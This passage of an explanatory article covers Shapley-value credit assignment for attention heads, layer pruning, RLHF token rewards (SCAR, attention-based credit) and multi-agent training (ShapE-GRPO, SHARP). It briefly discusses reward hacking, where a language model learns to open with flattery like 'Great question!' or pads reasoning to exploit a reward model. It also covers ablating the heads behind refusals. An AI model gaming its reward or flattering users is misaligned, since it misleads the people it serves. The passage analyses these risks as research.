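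Suppose a detector head recognizes harmful requests, and either of two later heads can turn its signal into a refusal. Normally the main head does this and the spare head is inactive. The model refuses with probability 0.9 if the detector and at least one later head are working, and never refuses otherwise.

| Head | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value | Shapley value if the later heads count as one player |
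|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Main | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 for the pair |
| Spare | 0 | 0.15 | |

Single ablations miss both later heads. A search that adds one head at a time to the ablated set would choose the detector and then stop, because removing the detector already ends refusals. The Shapley value gives the later heads some credit, because in some orders the spare is already off when the main head is removed. This only partly corrects the problem, since the two heads' credits add up to half of the detector's, even though removing both ends refusals just as surely as removing the detector.

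The symmetry axiom also gives the main and spare heads equal credit, although only the main head contributes in normal use. Equal credit is reasonable if the question is which heads could support a refusal, but wrong if the question is which heads produced a particular refusal. Looking at the heads' activity in the intact model would answer the second question.

### Most coalitions are broken networks

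Correcting for backups requires measuring a part's contribution in networks with many other parts missing, and most of these networks barely function. Ghorbani and Zou found that Inception-v3 stopped working after they removed about 10% of its filters at random. Since the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, about 90% of the weight falls on networks that can't classify images.

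This did little harm in their case. Accuracy can't fall much once it is near zero, so the contributions they skipped were small. Nearly all the credit came from networks that still had at least 90% of their filters. Their removal test also started from the full network, so it tested the scores under the same conditions in which they were computed.

Layer pruning gives a more direct test. Ding and colleagues normally sampled coalitions that kept 18 to 30 of the 32 layers. As a check, they also sampled coalitions completely at random, using the same number of evaluations. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text after pruning with each set of scores and with SLEB.

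| Layers removed | Scores from coalitions of 18–30 layers | Scores from random coalitions | SLEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 29.7 | 19.5 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 60.0 | 27.5 |
| 12 | 38.1 | 115.6 | 58.1 |

Scores from random coalitions did worse than SLEB at every level. Other mixtures with more small coalitions also did worse than the usual range when many layers were removed. The successful scores are therefore closer to a semivalue that ignores small coalitions than to Shapley values, and they don't satisfy efficiency. Ding and colleagues didn't test true Shapley weights, which would put half the weight on coalitions with 15 or fewer of the other 31 layers. For pruning, it seems better to give up the efficiency axiom and sample networks about as complete as the one that will be used.

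Broken networks could distort Shapley values more when the score has no lower limit. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, studied ten attention heads in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", and the score was how strongly the model preferred the right name. With only ten heads, they could measure all 1,024 coalitions, using mean ablation for the heads left out.

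Aghilar and colleagues reported the range of each head's marginal contributions instead of its Shapley value. Head 10.0 lowered the score by 0.24 when it was the only one of the ten switched on, but raised it by 0.78 in its best coalition. The contribution of head 9.6 ranged from −1.21 to +0.19. They link the negative figure to backup behaviour, but a head that only has a substitute should add about zero, so the harm may come from an unusual combination of missing heads. A Shapley value would average over such cases without showing them.

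Training can make partial networks less strange. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of their gender classifier with dropout. It still worked well after almost half of its filters were removed, starting with the lowest-scoring, but removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still ruined it. Its Shapley values were also closer to zero. A part's score therefore depends partly on how well training prepared the rest of the network to work without it.

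### Circuits that work only as a whole

The efficiency axiom requires the credits to add up to the network's full score, even when no part can do anything alone. As with the safe that needs two keys, the credits don't show which combinations of parts work. In the refusal example, a developer can't tell from either 0.6 or 0.45 that refusals stop without the detector.

*MinShap* (2026) describes a condition that would make this less of a problem. Under this condition, if restoring a part has no effect when certain other parts are on, it still has no effect when more parts are turned on as well. The detector violates the condition because it has no effect until one of the later heads is on. *MinShap* warns that the condition may fail when circuits are redundant, interact strongly or reorganize after an ablation.

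According to *Mechanist* (2026), circuit discovery searches directly for a small set of connections that together reproduce a behaviour, and researchers then check this set on new inputs. One common method removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the behaviour. In the refusal example, this method could discard the main head and keep the spare, or the reverse. Either circuit would work, but if a developer disabled it by removing its later head, the model would still refuse.

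Efficiency is more useful when there is a definite quantity to divide. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) first measures the importance of a whole attention head, then splits it among the head's three inputs. The query and key determine which tokens the head reads, and the value determines what it copies from them. Three inputs form only eight coalitions, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly. When an input is left out of a coalition, its replacement is taken from a corrupted version of the prompt. The credits add up to the head's importance. However, the head multiplies queries by keys, so part of their credit is a joint effect split equally between them.

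Additivity also has a practical use. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that can't share patient data. Each could calculate the filters' scores on its own patients, and adding these up would give the scores for the combined test. Similarly, developers can calculate a head's credit separately for each type of harmful request and average the results.

### Scoring a probe instead of the network

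Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept, which would make features better players than neurons.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on film reviews with GPT-2 small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the features whether a review is positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then changed 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's predictions between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

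For a linear probe, the sizes of the SHAP scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the sizes of the shifts. The signs of the scores did not predict the direction of the shifts (correlation −0.05), while the probe's own weights had a correlation of 0.41. With a more complex probe, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that their scores are right.

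The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. With a linear probe, a feature's score for one review is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these scores over 2,000 reviews from the same dataset that supplied the average, so the positive and negative differences nearly cancel and the sign of the averaged score is mostly sampling noise. Scores for individual reviews predicted direction better, but their correlation with the measured effects was still only about 0.14.

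The experiment also scored features using a probe but tested them on GPT-2. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses its next word. The null-player axiom does not require such a feature to get zero credit, because the feature is not a null player in the probe's game. Using GPT-2's own preference between the two words as the coalition value would avoid this problem. With 116 features and 1,000 orders, that would take at most 116,000 coalition values, fewer than Dixit and colleagues needed for a far larger model.

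## What happens when a reward-model score is divided among tokens?

The credits discussed so far help people understand or edit a finished model. Developers can also feed credits back into training, where an error in the split changes what the model learns. They usually do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes a response, a reward model gives the whole response one score, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores.

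### One score for many choices

A language model chooses one token at a time, but the reward arrives only after the last token. If a 50-token response scores 2, the score doesn't show which of the 50 choices contributed to it. The training algorithm has to infer this by comparing many responses.

Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys ways of doing this. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, has the model answer each prompt several times and subtracts the average score from each answer's score. Every token in an answer then gets the same encouragement, whether it chose the method or formatted the result. Answers to hard math problems can run to more than 30,000 tokens. (ShapE-GRPO, which the next section covers, changes the credit for whole answers.)

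PPO, the algorithm behind the training experiments in this section, also trains a critic, a network that predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. If r_t is the reward at token t and C_t is the critic's prediction just before that token, PPO judges the token by

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\bigl[r_{t+l} + C_{t+l+1} - C_{t+l}\bigr]$$

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and C is zero after the last token. The sum starts at token t because a choice normally can't affect rewards that the model has already received. A reward that arrives l tokens later has a direct weight of λ^l. If λ is 0.95, a final reward 50 tokens away has a weight of about 8%. Early tokens therefore depend mostly on the critic's predictions, and the critic is still learning too.

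In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the small model GPT-2 to write positive film reviews in four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. With a single final reward, training became less stable as the reviews got longer, and the model often lost good behaviour it had already learned. Dividing the reward evenly among the tokens kept training stable at every length, although an even split carries no information about which tokens matter. Some of the benefit of any split therefore comes just from delivering reward earlier.

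### Credit from the reward model's attention

Chan and colleagues' own method, attention-based credit, is meant to give more reward to the tokens that matter. A typical reward model computes its score at the last token of a response, and its attention weights indicate how much it draws on each earlier token. The method takes these weights from the model's last layer, averages them over the attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1. Each token then gets its weight times the final score. The reward model already computes the weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

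For a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model, the average reward during training was 5.78 with a single final reward, 6.44 with an even split and 6.55 with attention-based credit, so the even split achieved most of the gain from attention-based credit. On film reviews, the even split did worse than the single reward (6.60 against 7.21), while attention-based credit reached 8.32. An automated judge rated the dialogue model trained with attention-based credit above the one trained with a single reward in 69% of comparisons.

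Attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the final score. An insult in an otherwise excellent response would get a small bonus. Chan and colleagues suggest that attribution methods that detect negative contributions could help, though they would require more computation.

### How SCAR divides the score

*SCAR* (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards; Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward-model score among parts of a response. The players can be tokens, phrases or sentences.

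To find v(S), SCAR keeps the units in S in their original order, puts empty spaces where the other units were, and runs the reward model on the prompt and the remaining text. With every unit present, v is the ordinary score of the response, R. With no units present, Cao and colleagues define v as 0. They then estimate each unit's credit and deliver it as a reward at the unit's last token. The full reward at token t is

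$$r_t = k_t + \alpha\,\phi_{(t)} + (1-\alpha)\,R\cdot\mathbf{1}[t = T]$$

Here k_t is the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original language model, φ₍ₜ₎ is the credit of the unit that ends at token t (or zero if none does), and T is the last token. The weight α ranges from 0, which gives ordinary RLHF, to 1, where the credits replace the final score. If a response scores 10, α is 0.8 and one word has a credit of 4, the model gets 3.2 at that word, 0.8 times the credit at each other unit, and 2 from the final score at the last token.

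In one example, the model continued a review that began "While some scenes were". It wrote that they were initially disturbing to sit through but contributed to a powerful and moving story. SCAR gave "moving" a credit of +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, and gave "disturbing to sit through" negative credit. An attention-based method put much of the reward on the final full stop.

### Grouping the words

A 53-token summary has about 9 quadrillion coalitions, so computing exact Shapley values is impractical. To reduce the computation, Cao and colleagues use larger units for longer responses: tokens for very short ones, phrases from a grammar parser for medium ones, and sentences for long ones. They also replace Shapley values with Owen values, which average over fewer orders of arrival.

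To calculate Owen values, we put the players into groups and average only over the orders in which each group's members arrive one after another. In the bakery from the first section, if Ann and Ben form a group, Cara must arrive before or after both of them, which leaves four of the six orders.

| Grouping | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Ann and Ben together | 15 | 9 | 6 |
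| Ben and Cara together | 18 | 9 | 3 |

The credits still add up to 30 dollars, but Cara's share doubles from 3 to 6 depending on the grouping. Owen values also weaken the symmetry axiom. Suppose three words earn 1 point together and nothing if any is missing. The Shapley value gives each word 1/3. If the parser groups the first two words, the Owen value gives them 1/4 each and the third 1/2, although all three contribute in the same way.

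SCAR uses the SHAP software package for these calculations. According to SHAP's documentation, the running time grows with the square of the number of players if the groups form a balanced tree, in which each group splits into parts of similar size. Groups based on grammar may not form a balanced tree. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* describes a related routine that accepts any nested grouping, but the computation at each level doubles with every extra member of a group.

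Larger units save time but hide differences within a unit. If a sentence contains a helpful fact worth +3 and a rude remark worth −3, its credit may be zero, so neither part gets a useful signal. A one-sentence response has only one player, so sentence-level SCAR gives it roughly the same single reward as ordinary RLHF.

Using phrases instead of tokens as players saves a lot of time, however. For 1,000 training steps on the summarization task described below, Cao and colleagues needed 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases. The rewards rose at a similar rate per step. When they compared methods by GPU time, SCAR with phrases reached the highest reward, while SCAR with tokens lagged behind attention-based credit. Each comparison used only one training run per method because token-level training took so much GPU time.

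### Results on three tasks

Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on three tasks:

- Film reviews: GPT-2 small continued reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive ones. Responses had 16 to 24 tokens, and α was 0.8.
- Summaries: Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts in up to 53 tokens. The reward model, also with a billion parameters, agreed with human preferences about 74% of the time. α was 1.
- Dialogue: OpenLLaMA-7B answered requests from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, using up to 256 tokens and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. α was 0.8.

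The comparison methods were a single final reward, an even split and attention-based credit. The table shows the average reward on test prompts over five training runs. Shuyuan Zhang, who co-wrote the SCAR paper, reports the same results in a later research proposal, *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025).

| Task | Final reward only | Even split | Attention | SCAR |
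|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR scores highest on every task, and its lead is clearest on summaries. On film reviews, its lead over attention-based credit is smaller than the spread in the attention-based scores. Repeated reinforcement learning runs usually differ, so the spreads of 0.00 may not measure the variation between runs.

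In the dialogue row, both the even split and attention-based credit did worse than a single final reward, whereas Chan and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset with the same families of models. They averaged rewards during training instead of testing the finished model, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the reversed ranking suggests that training settings matter a great deal. SCAR's lead of 0.38 over the single reward is too small to rule out training settings as the cause.

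These scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so they measure how well each method optimized the reward, which may not match how good the responses are. Cao and colleagues therefore also used other language models to compare responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 1,000 summaries, and GPT-4 Turbo judged 1,000 dialogue responses.

| Task | SCAR preferred to final reward only | SCAR preferred to attention |
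|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| Dialogue | 56.3% | 54.9% |

These results are better evidence of real improvement, though the gains are modest. The judges didn't compare SCAR with an even split, so their comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the reward by content.

### A similar method with a different split

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, also calculate SHAP scores for tokens. But before using the scores as rewards, they apply a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. They then multiply each share by the final score.

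Applying a softmax to the tokens' Shapley values and multiplying by the final score loses much of what those values measure. Suppose two tokens have credits of 3 and −1, which add up to a score of 2. After the softmax and multiplication, they get about 1.96 and 0.04, so the harmful token gets a small reward. If the credits are 1 and −3, the score is −2, and the formula as written gives about −1.96 to the helpful token and −0.04 to the harmful one, so the helpful token gets nearly all the penalty.

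On the helpfulness dataset, training with these SHAP-based rewards led to an average test score of 5.91, compared with 5.94 for a single final reward and 6.24 for attention-based credit. An automated judge preferred the SHAP-trained model's responses to the original model's 54% of the time, compared with 49% for the single reward. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, SHAP had a higher reward than the single-reward method but a lower win rate.

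Koo and colleagues also combined SHAP with other signals and searched for the best weights over 25 short training runs. SHAP with LIME, another way of scoring tokens, reached 6.58 on the first dataset. Adding attention as a third signal reduced the score to 5.74, probably because the search was too short to find good weights. The softmax means that none of these results tests a true Shapley split, so they don't contradict SCAR's. (Koo and colleagues also state that Owen values always equal Shapley values, which the bakery example disproves.)

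### Any split with the right total keeps the optimum

Cao and colleagues prove that the language models that earn the highest expected reward with SCAR are the same ones that earn it with a single final reward. They present SCAR as potential-based shaping, a standard technique that gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. In text generation, the state is the text so far. SCAR's credits don't fit this form, because a unit's credit also depends on the text that comes after it.

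The proof works anyway, because it only adds up the rewards over a whole response:

$$\sum_t r_t = \sum_t k_t + \alpha \sum_i \phi_i + (1-\alpha)R = \sum_t k_t + R$$

Efficiency makes the credits add up to R, and the proof uses no other property of them. An even split would keep the same optimum, and so would giving the first token 1,000 points and the last token R − 1,000. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) had already proved in *RUDDER* that redistributing a delayed reward keeps the optimal behaviour if the total for each sequence stays the same. Chan and colleagues also appeal to potential-based shaping, but their potential includes the score of the finished response. Their conclusion holds, as SCAR's does, because the total for each sequence is unchanged.

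The other axioms are therefore useful here only if they make learning faster or more reliable. An even split already satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, and breaks only the fourth, the null-player axiom. Satisfying that axiom plausibly helps, because rewarding words that have no effect on the score adds noise to training. SCAR's higher scores than the even split are consistent with this.

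But many rules that need less computation also give null players nothing. Leave-one-out scores for N units need only N + 1 runs of the reward model. They don't usually add up to R, but a developer could add the difference to the reward at the last token, which would restore the total and leave the optimum unchanged. Cao and colleagues didn't test such a rule. Their results support giving units credit according to what they contribute, but don't show that averaging over orders of arrival is worth the extra computation.

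### When later words change earlier rewards

The invariance proof covers only which model gets the highest total reward, so a learning algorithm may still move away from that model. PPO evaluates each token by the rewards from that token onward, which makes sense only if the token can't change earlier rewards. SCAR doesn't meet this condition, because a token can change the rewards given to the tokens before it.

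Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is fixed, and the model chooses A or B as the second. The first token and A each score 0 alone, but together they score 2. B scores 1 alone and 1.5 after the first token. A therefore gives the better response.

| Second token | First token's credit | Second token's credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

For example, the first token's credit with B is 0.25, the average of 0 (when it arrives first) and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 (when it arrives second). An algorithm that counts only rewards from the second step on gets 1 for A and 1.25 for B, so it ranks the worse response higher. It leaves out the 0.75 that choosing A would add to the first token's credit.

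The critic can't correct this. Its prediction before the second token depends only on the prompt and the first token, so PPO subtracts the same number from both options. Mixing in the final score can help. In this example, the algorithm favors A if α is below 2/3, but SCAR's experiments used α values of 0.8 and 1.

This example follows from SCAR's definitions. The experiments didn't measure how often such reversals happen. Reversals can happen only when tokens interact, because otherwise a later token doesn't affect an earlier token's credit. SCAR's results suggest that reversals didn't ruin training on these tasks, but they might have slowed it.

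Crediting each token with all the rewards in the response would restore the correct preference, but every token would then get the same total, so dividing the reward would have no effect. An even split can also reverse the preference when responses differ in length. After one token, a two-token response that scores 2 has 1 point still to come, while a three-token response that scores 1.8 has 1.2.

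Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer to credit each step with the change in the expected final reward, given only what has happened so far. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose A or B. After the first token, the expected score is 1.75. Choosing A raises it to 2, for a credit of +0.25, and choosing B lowers it to 1.5, for a credit of −0.25. These credits favor A, and no later token can change them. The researchers prove that a split of this kind leaves no expected reward for later steps, which makes learning much easier if the predictions are accurate.

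These credits are marginal contributions in the order of writing, with the model's continuations standing in for the absent tokens. Using a single order violates the symmetry axiom, as it did when the bakers were paid by order of arrival, but it can help in training. Suppose a response gives the correct answer in one sentence and repeats it in the next. The reward model gives 1 point to either sentence alone and 0.9 to both together, because it slightly penalizes repetition. If the model stops after the first sentence, it gets no further credit. If it repeats itself, the Shapley value gives the second sentence 0.45, so training that counts only later rewards encourages repetition. Under the writing-order rule, repeating the answer can't earn positive credit, because it never raises the expected score.

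### Scoring text that nobody wrote

Averaging over all orders also requires the reward model to score fragments that the language model never produced, such as the end of a sentence without its beginning. The reward model learned from complete responses, so its scores for fragments may be unreliable. Shuyuan Zhang criticizes earlier methods for scoring partial responses outside the reward model's training data, but SCAR does this too. Cao and colleagues list as a limitation SCAR's assumption that the reward model can score partial text.

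Shapley credits can mislead even when the fragments are scored accurately. Suppose a response joins the phrases "Do not" and "mix bleach with ammonia". The full warning scores 2, "Do not" alone scores 0, and "mix bleach with ammonia" alone scores −4 because it is dangerous advice. The credits are 3 for "Do not" and −1 for the rest. A safe but useless ending, "worry about cleaning products", might score 0 alone and 0.5 after "Do not", for a credit of 0.25. Training on these credits would therefore favor following "Do not" with the useless ending over completing the correct warning.

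Treating the whole sentence as one unit avoids this fragment. The method that Cao and colleagues describe as ideal would also avoid it, by keeping the units in S fixed and having the language model write the rest. They used blanks because that was more practical. Most language models write from left to right, so they can easily continue a response from its start but can't easily fill gaps in the middle. As with input features, the choice of baseline affects the credits, but here it also affects the model's later behaviour.

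SCAR sets the empty response's score to zero, which causes another problem. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses, so adding 5 points to every score would leave the model's predicted preferences unchanged. In SCAR, however, the empty response would stay at 0 while every other coalition gained 5 points. The first unit in each ordering would get the extra 5 points, so the Shapley value, which averages over orderings, would rise by 5/N for each of the N units.

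A fifth sentence that has no effect on any reward-model score would then get a credit of 1, so training would encourage filler. The null-player axiom still holds for v as Cao and colleagues define it, but it doesn't prevent this, because the sentence raises v from 0 to 5 when it arrives first and so isn't a null player. Setting v(no units) to the reward model's score for an actual blank response would solve the problem. The credits would then add up to R minus the blank score, and adding the blank score to the reward at the last token would restore the original total.

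### Rewards that only check the answer

Much recent training for math and programming replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR may not suit this setup, because the program can't score partial reasoning. Their experiments didn't include reasoning tasks.

If the checker checks only whether the final number is right, every coalition that contains the final line scores 1 and every other coalition scores 0. The earlier steps are null players in this game, so the final line gets all the credit, even if the model could never have found the answer without those steps. With α = 1, SCAR would then give the same reward as an ordinary final reward, at almost the same time.

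A better score for partial reasoning is the chance that the model will reach the right answer from that point. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes VinePPO, which estimates that chance by having the model finish the solution several times. If 3 of 10 continuations succeed before a step and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the step raised the estimated chance of success by 0.5. Each estimate uses the solution as written up to that point, so the method avoids strange fragments, and later text doesn't affect earlier estimates.

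This method again requires a lot of computation, since ten continuations after each of 100 steps would mean 1,000 extra runs for one solution. The estimate also depends on the model that writes the continuations. A step may look useless because the current model can't build on it, even if a better model could. Chenchen Zhang adds that feeding the text back into a model may not reproduce its exact internal state, which makes the comparison noisier.

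### Passing on the reward model's mistakes

The efficiency axiom guarantees that the credits add up to the reward model's score, even if that score is wrong. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point to any response that opens with "Great question!", regardless of what follows. With a single final reward, the effect of that phrase is mixed with everything else that affects the score. SCAR gives the point directly to those words, so the language model may learn to flatter people sooner. Chan and colleagues warn that their method could make such reward hacking worse for the same reason, though they saw no more of it than with ordinary RLHF.

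Efficiency does offer some protection against another kind of exploitation, padding. When a reward model scores each reasoning step separately and training adds up the scores, a language model can earn more by adding safe steps. The PURE method (2025), described in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum, so many good steps can't make up for a bad one. With SCAR, extra steps raise the total only if the reward model gives the longer response a higher score. But as the repeated answer showed, a learner that ignores earlier credits may still have an incentive to add steps.

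Cao and colleagues offer some evidence that SCAR's gains don't come from producing strange text. On film reviews, it achieved a higher reward than ordinary RLHF for the same amount of drift from the original language model. But the same sentiment classifier guided training and measured the reward, so this comparison wouldn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. The separate judges are a better check, and using them throughout training would show whether responses keep improving as the reward rises. Developers could also run the earlier "Great question!" test on the phrases that receive the most credit, before the language model learns to overuse them.

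## How should a shared reward be divided among agents or candidate answers?

Whole answers and agents are easier to remove than the tokens of a response, because a list of suggestions is still a list without one of them, and a team of software agents can often carry on without a member. But a split that looks fair can train a player to do something that hurts the group.

### Several answers, one reward

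People often ask a language model for several answers and then use the best one. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains models for this situation. The reward for a set of answers is the rating of its best answer. Ordinary GRPO gives every answer in the set that same reward, so a poor answer is rewarded as much as the best one.

ShapE-GRPO treats the answers as players. The coalition value v(S) is the highest rating in S, and an empty set is worth zero. If a user rates three answers 5, 4 and 3, the set earns 5 points. Any of the three answers could supply the first 3 points. Either of the top two could supply the fourth point, and only the best can supply the fifth.

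As with Dubey's road and bridge, the answers that can supply a layer share it equally, and each answer's credit is the sum of its shares. The third answer gets 3/3 = 1, the second gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and the best gets 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. In general, if the ratings in descending order are r₁ to r_K, and r_{K+1} is zero, the credit of the answer in position j is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{k=j}^{K} \frac{r_k - r_{k+1}}{k}$$

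The table compares these credits with two simpler splits.

| Rating | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score | Winner takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 5 |

ShapE-GRPO then multiplies each credit by the number of answers, which gives 7.5, 4.5 and 3 here. These average 5, so if the answers are equally long, the total reward over their tokens is the same as with GRPO. Any reasoning the model writes before the list keeps the full reward of 5. If answers are either right or wrong and m of the K answers are right, each right answer gets K/m and each wrong one gets 0.

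The axioms fit this game unusually well. The order of the suggestions doesn't change which one is best, so averaging over orders loses no relevant information. Every subset is a shorter list that a user could receive, whereas SCAR has to score broken sentences. The prompt asks for a fixed number of answers, so the model can't increase its reward by padding the list. Exact credits also take little computation, because training already needs a rating for each answer and the rest is a few subtractions and divisions.

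### Tests on summaries, code and films

Ai and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B to give four answers per prompt. GPT-5.2 graded its summaries of scientific papers from 0 to 1, and its short data-science programs had to pass tests. It also recommended films to Netflix users, with or without seeing their past ratings. Each film scored the user's rating out of 5, or zero if the user had never rated it. The table shows the average score of the best answer.

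| Task | Before training | GRPO | Winner takes all | ShapE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Programs | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Films, with past ratings | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Films, without past ratings | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

ShapE-GRPO did best on all four tests, and it also beat GRPO on all four with Llama 3.1 8B. On the film task with past ratings, it levelled off after about 160 training steps, compared with about 240 for GRPO.

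However, the programming result suggests that something other than the Shapley split affected the scores. A program either passes or fails, and winner-takes-all divides its reward equally among tied winners, so both it and ShapE-GRPO give correct programs equal shares and the others nothing. The two methods can differ only in the size of the rewards, since the description of winner-takes-all doesn't mention multiplying by four. Yet ShapE-GRPO solved 37 more of the 400 test problems than winner-takes-all, twice its lead over GRPO. That gap must come from the size of the rewards or from variation between training runs.

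The comparison with GRPO has another weakness. Ai and colleagues generated only one list per prompt, so GRPO had no other lists to compare it with and used the raw reward, while ShapE-GRPO could still distinguish between answers within the list. ShapE-GRPO's advantage might shrink if GRPO had several lists to compare, as it normally does. The experiments also didn't include leave-one-out scores, which would have shown whether giving credit to the runners-up helps.

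### SHARP's credits for a planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training teams of language-model agents. In SHARP, a planner breaks a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code to complete them. One language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each.

An agent's reward has three parts. The first is 0.9 times the team's result, R, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is 0.9 times the agent's own credit, and the third is 0.1 times a score for making valid tool calls. The credit for worker m in a run τ is

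$$c_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau \text{ with } m\text{'s output masked})$$

The planner's credit is a constant times the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero.

The paper presents the worker credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but it is a leave-one-out score. (Chenchen Zhang's survey says SHARP samples coalitions, but SHARP's formula doesn't.) The two can differ when workers interact. Suppose a team of two workers earns 1. If either worker alone would be enough, both get a credit of 0, and if both are needed, each gets 1. The credits then add up to 0 or 2 instead of 1, which violates efficiency. Redundant workers do still get the first part of SHARP's reward.

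The table compares SHARP with MATPO, which trains a similar team using only a shared reward, and with a single agent trained with GRPO. All three used Qwen3-8B, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | SHARP | MATPO | Single-agent GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that need several facts) | 50.76 | 47.00 | 45.93 |
| GAIA-text (tasks for a general assistant) | 33.70 | 31.65 | 27.97 |
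| WebWalkerQA (finding information on websites) | 8.50 | 7.47 | 7.47 |
| FRAMES (combining several documents) | 37.29 | 37.10 | 30.20 |
| Average | 32.56 | 30.81 | 27.89 |

SHARP's headline results are relative gains of 23.66% over the average for single-agent methods and 14.05% over the average for multi-agent ones. Both averages include methods without any training. SHARP's relative gain over MATPO, the strongest comparison method, is 5.7%.

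The ablations suggest that crediting both roles helps. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00% with neither kind of credit, 47.60% with planner credit alone, 48.00% with worker credit alone, and 50.76% with both. But the test set has only 200 questions, so the single-role gains amount to one or two questions and the combined gain to seven or eight. Calculating the credits roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

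After training, 13.0% of the workers' contributions had positive credit, 4.4% had negative credit, and about 83% had none. The paper suggests that much of this work is redundant or neutral and calls for more aggressive pruning. But removing all the zero-credit workers at once could lose an essential fact, because two workers who both found it would each have zero credit.

Negative credit can also be unfair to an accurate worker. In one published example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties didn't exist yet. When SHARP masked this report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", and the paper classifies the worker as harmful. Training on such credits would discourage workers from correcting false assumptions in questions.

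### Fair shares and good incentives

Researchers who trained simpler agents had already developed similar ways to assign credit. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied difference rewards, which compare the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces a later step to COMA, a 2018 method that isolates the effect of each agent's action by comparing it with an average over the actions the agent might have taken instead.

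*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues with an early Shapley method for training teams, SQDDPG, in 2020. SQDDPG learns a Shapley Q-value, which estimates an agent's Shapley share of future reward. Han and colleagues later estimated coalition values with trained models of the environment. Learning many coalition values can make training unstable, so the 2026 framework instead trains the credits to satisfy the axioms directly.

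Difference rewards and Shapley values give agents different incentives. Let G be the team's reward, a_i the action of agent i, a_{−i} the actions of the others, and c_i the default action. The difference reward is

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does. If a different action raises D_i by 3 while the others act as before, it also raises G by 3. An agent can therefore increase its own difference reward only by helping the team.

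Shapley credits don't have this property. When agent i changes its behaviour, coalitions without i keep their old values, so its credit changes by

$$\Delta\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta v(S \cup \{i\})$$

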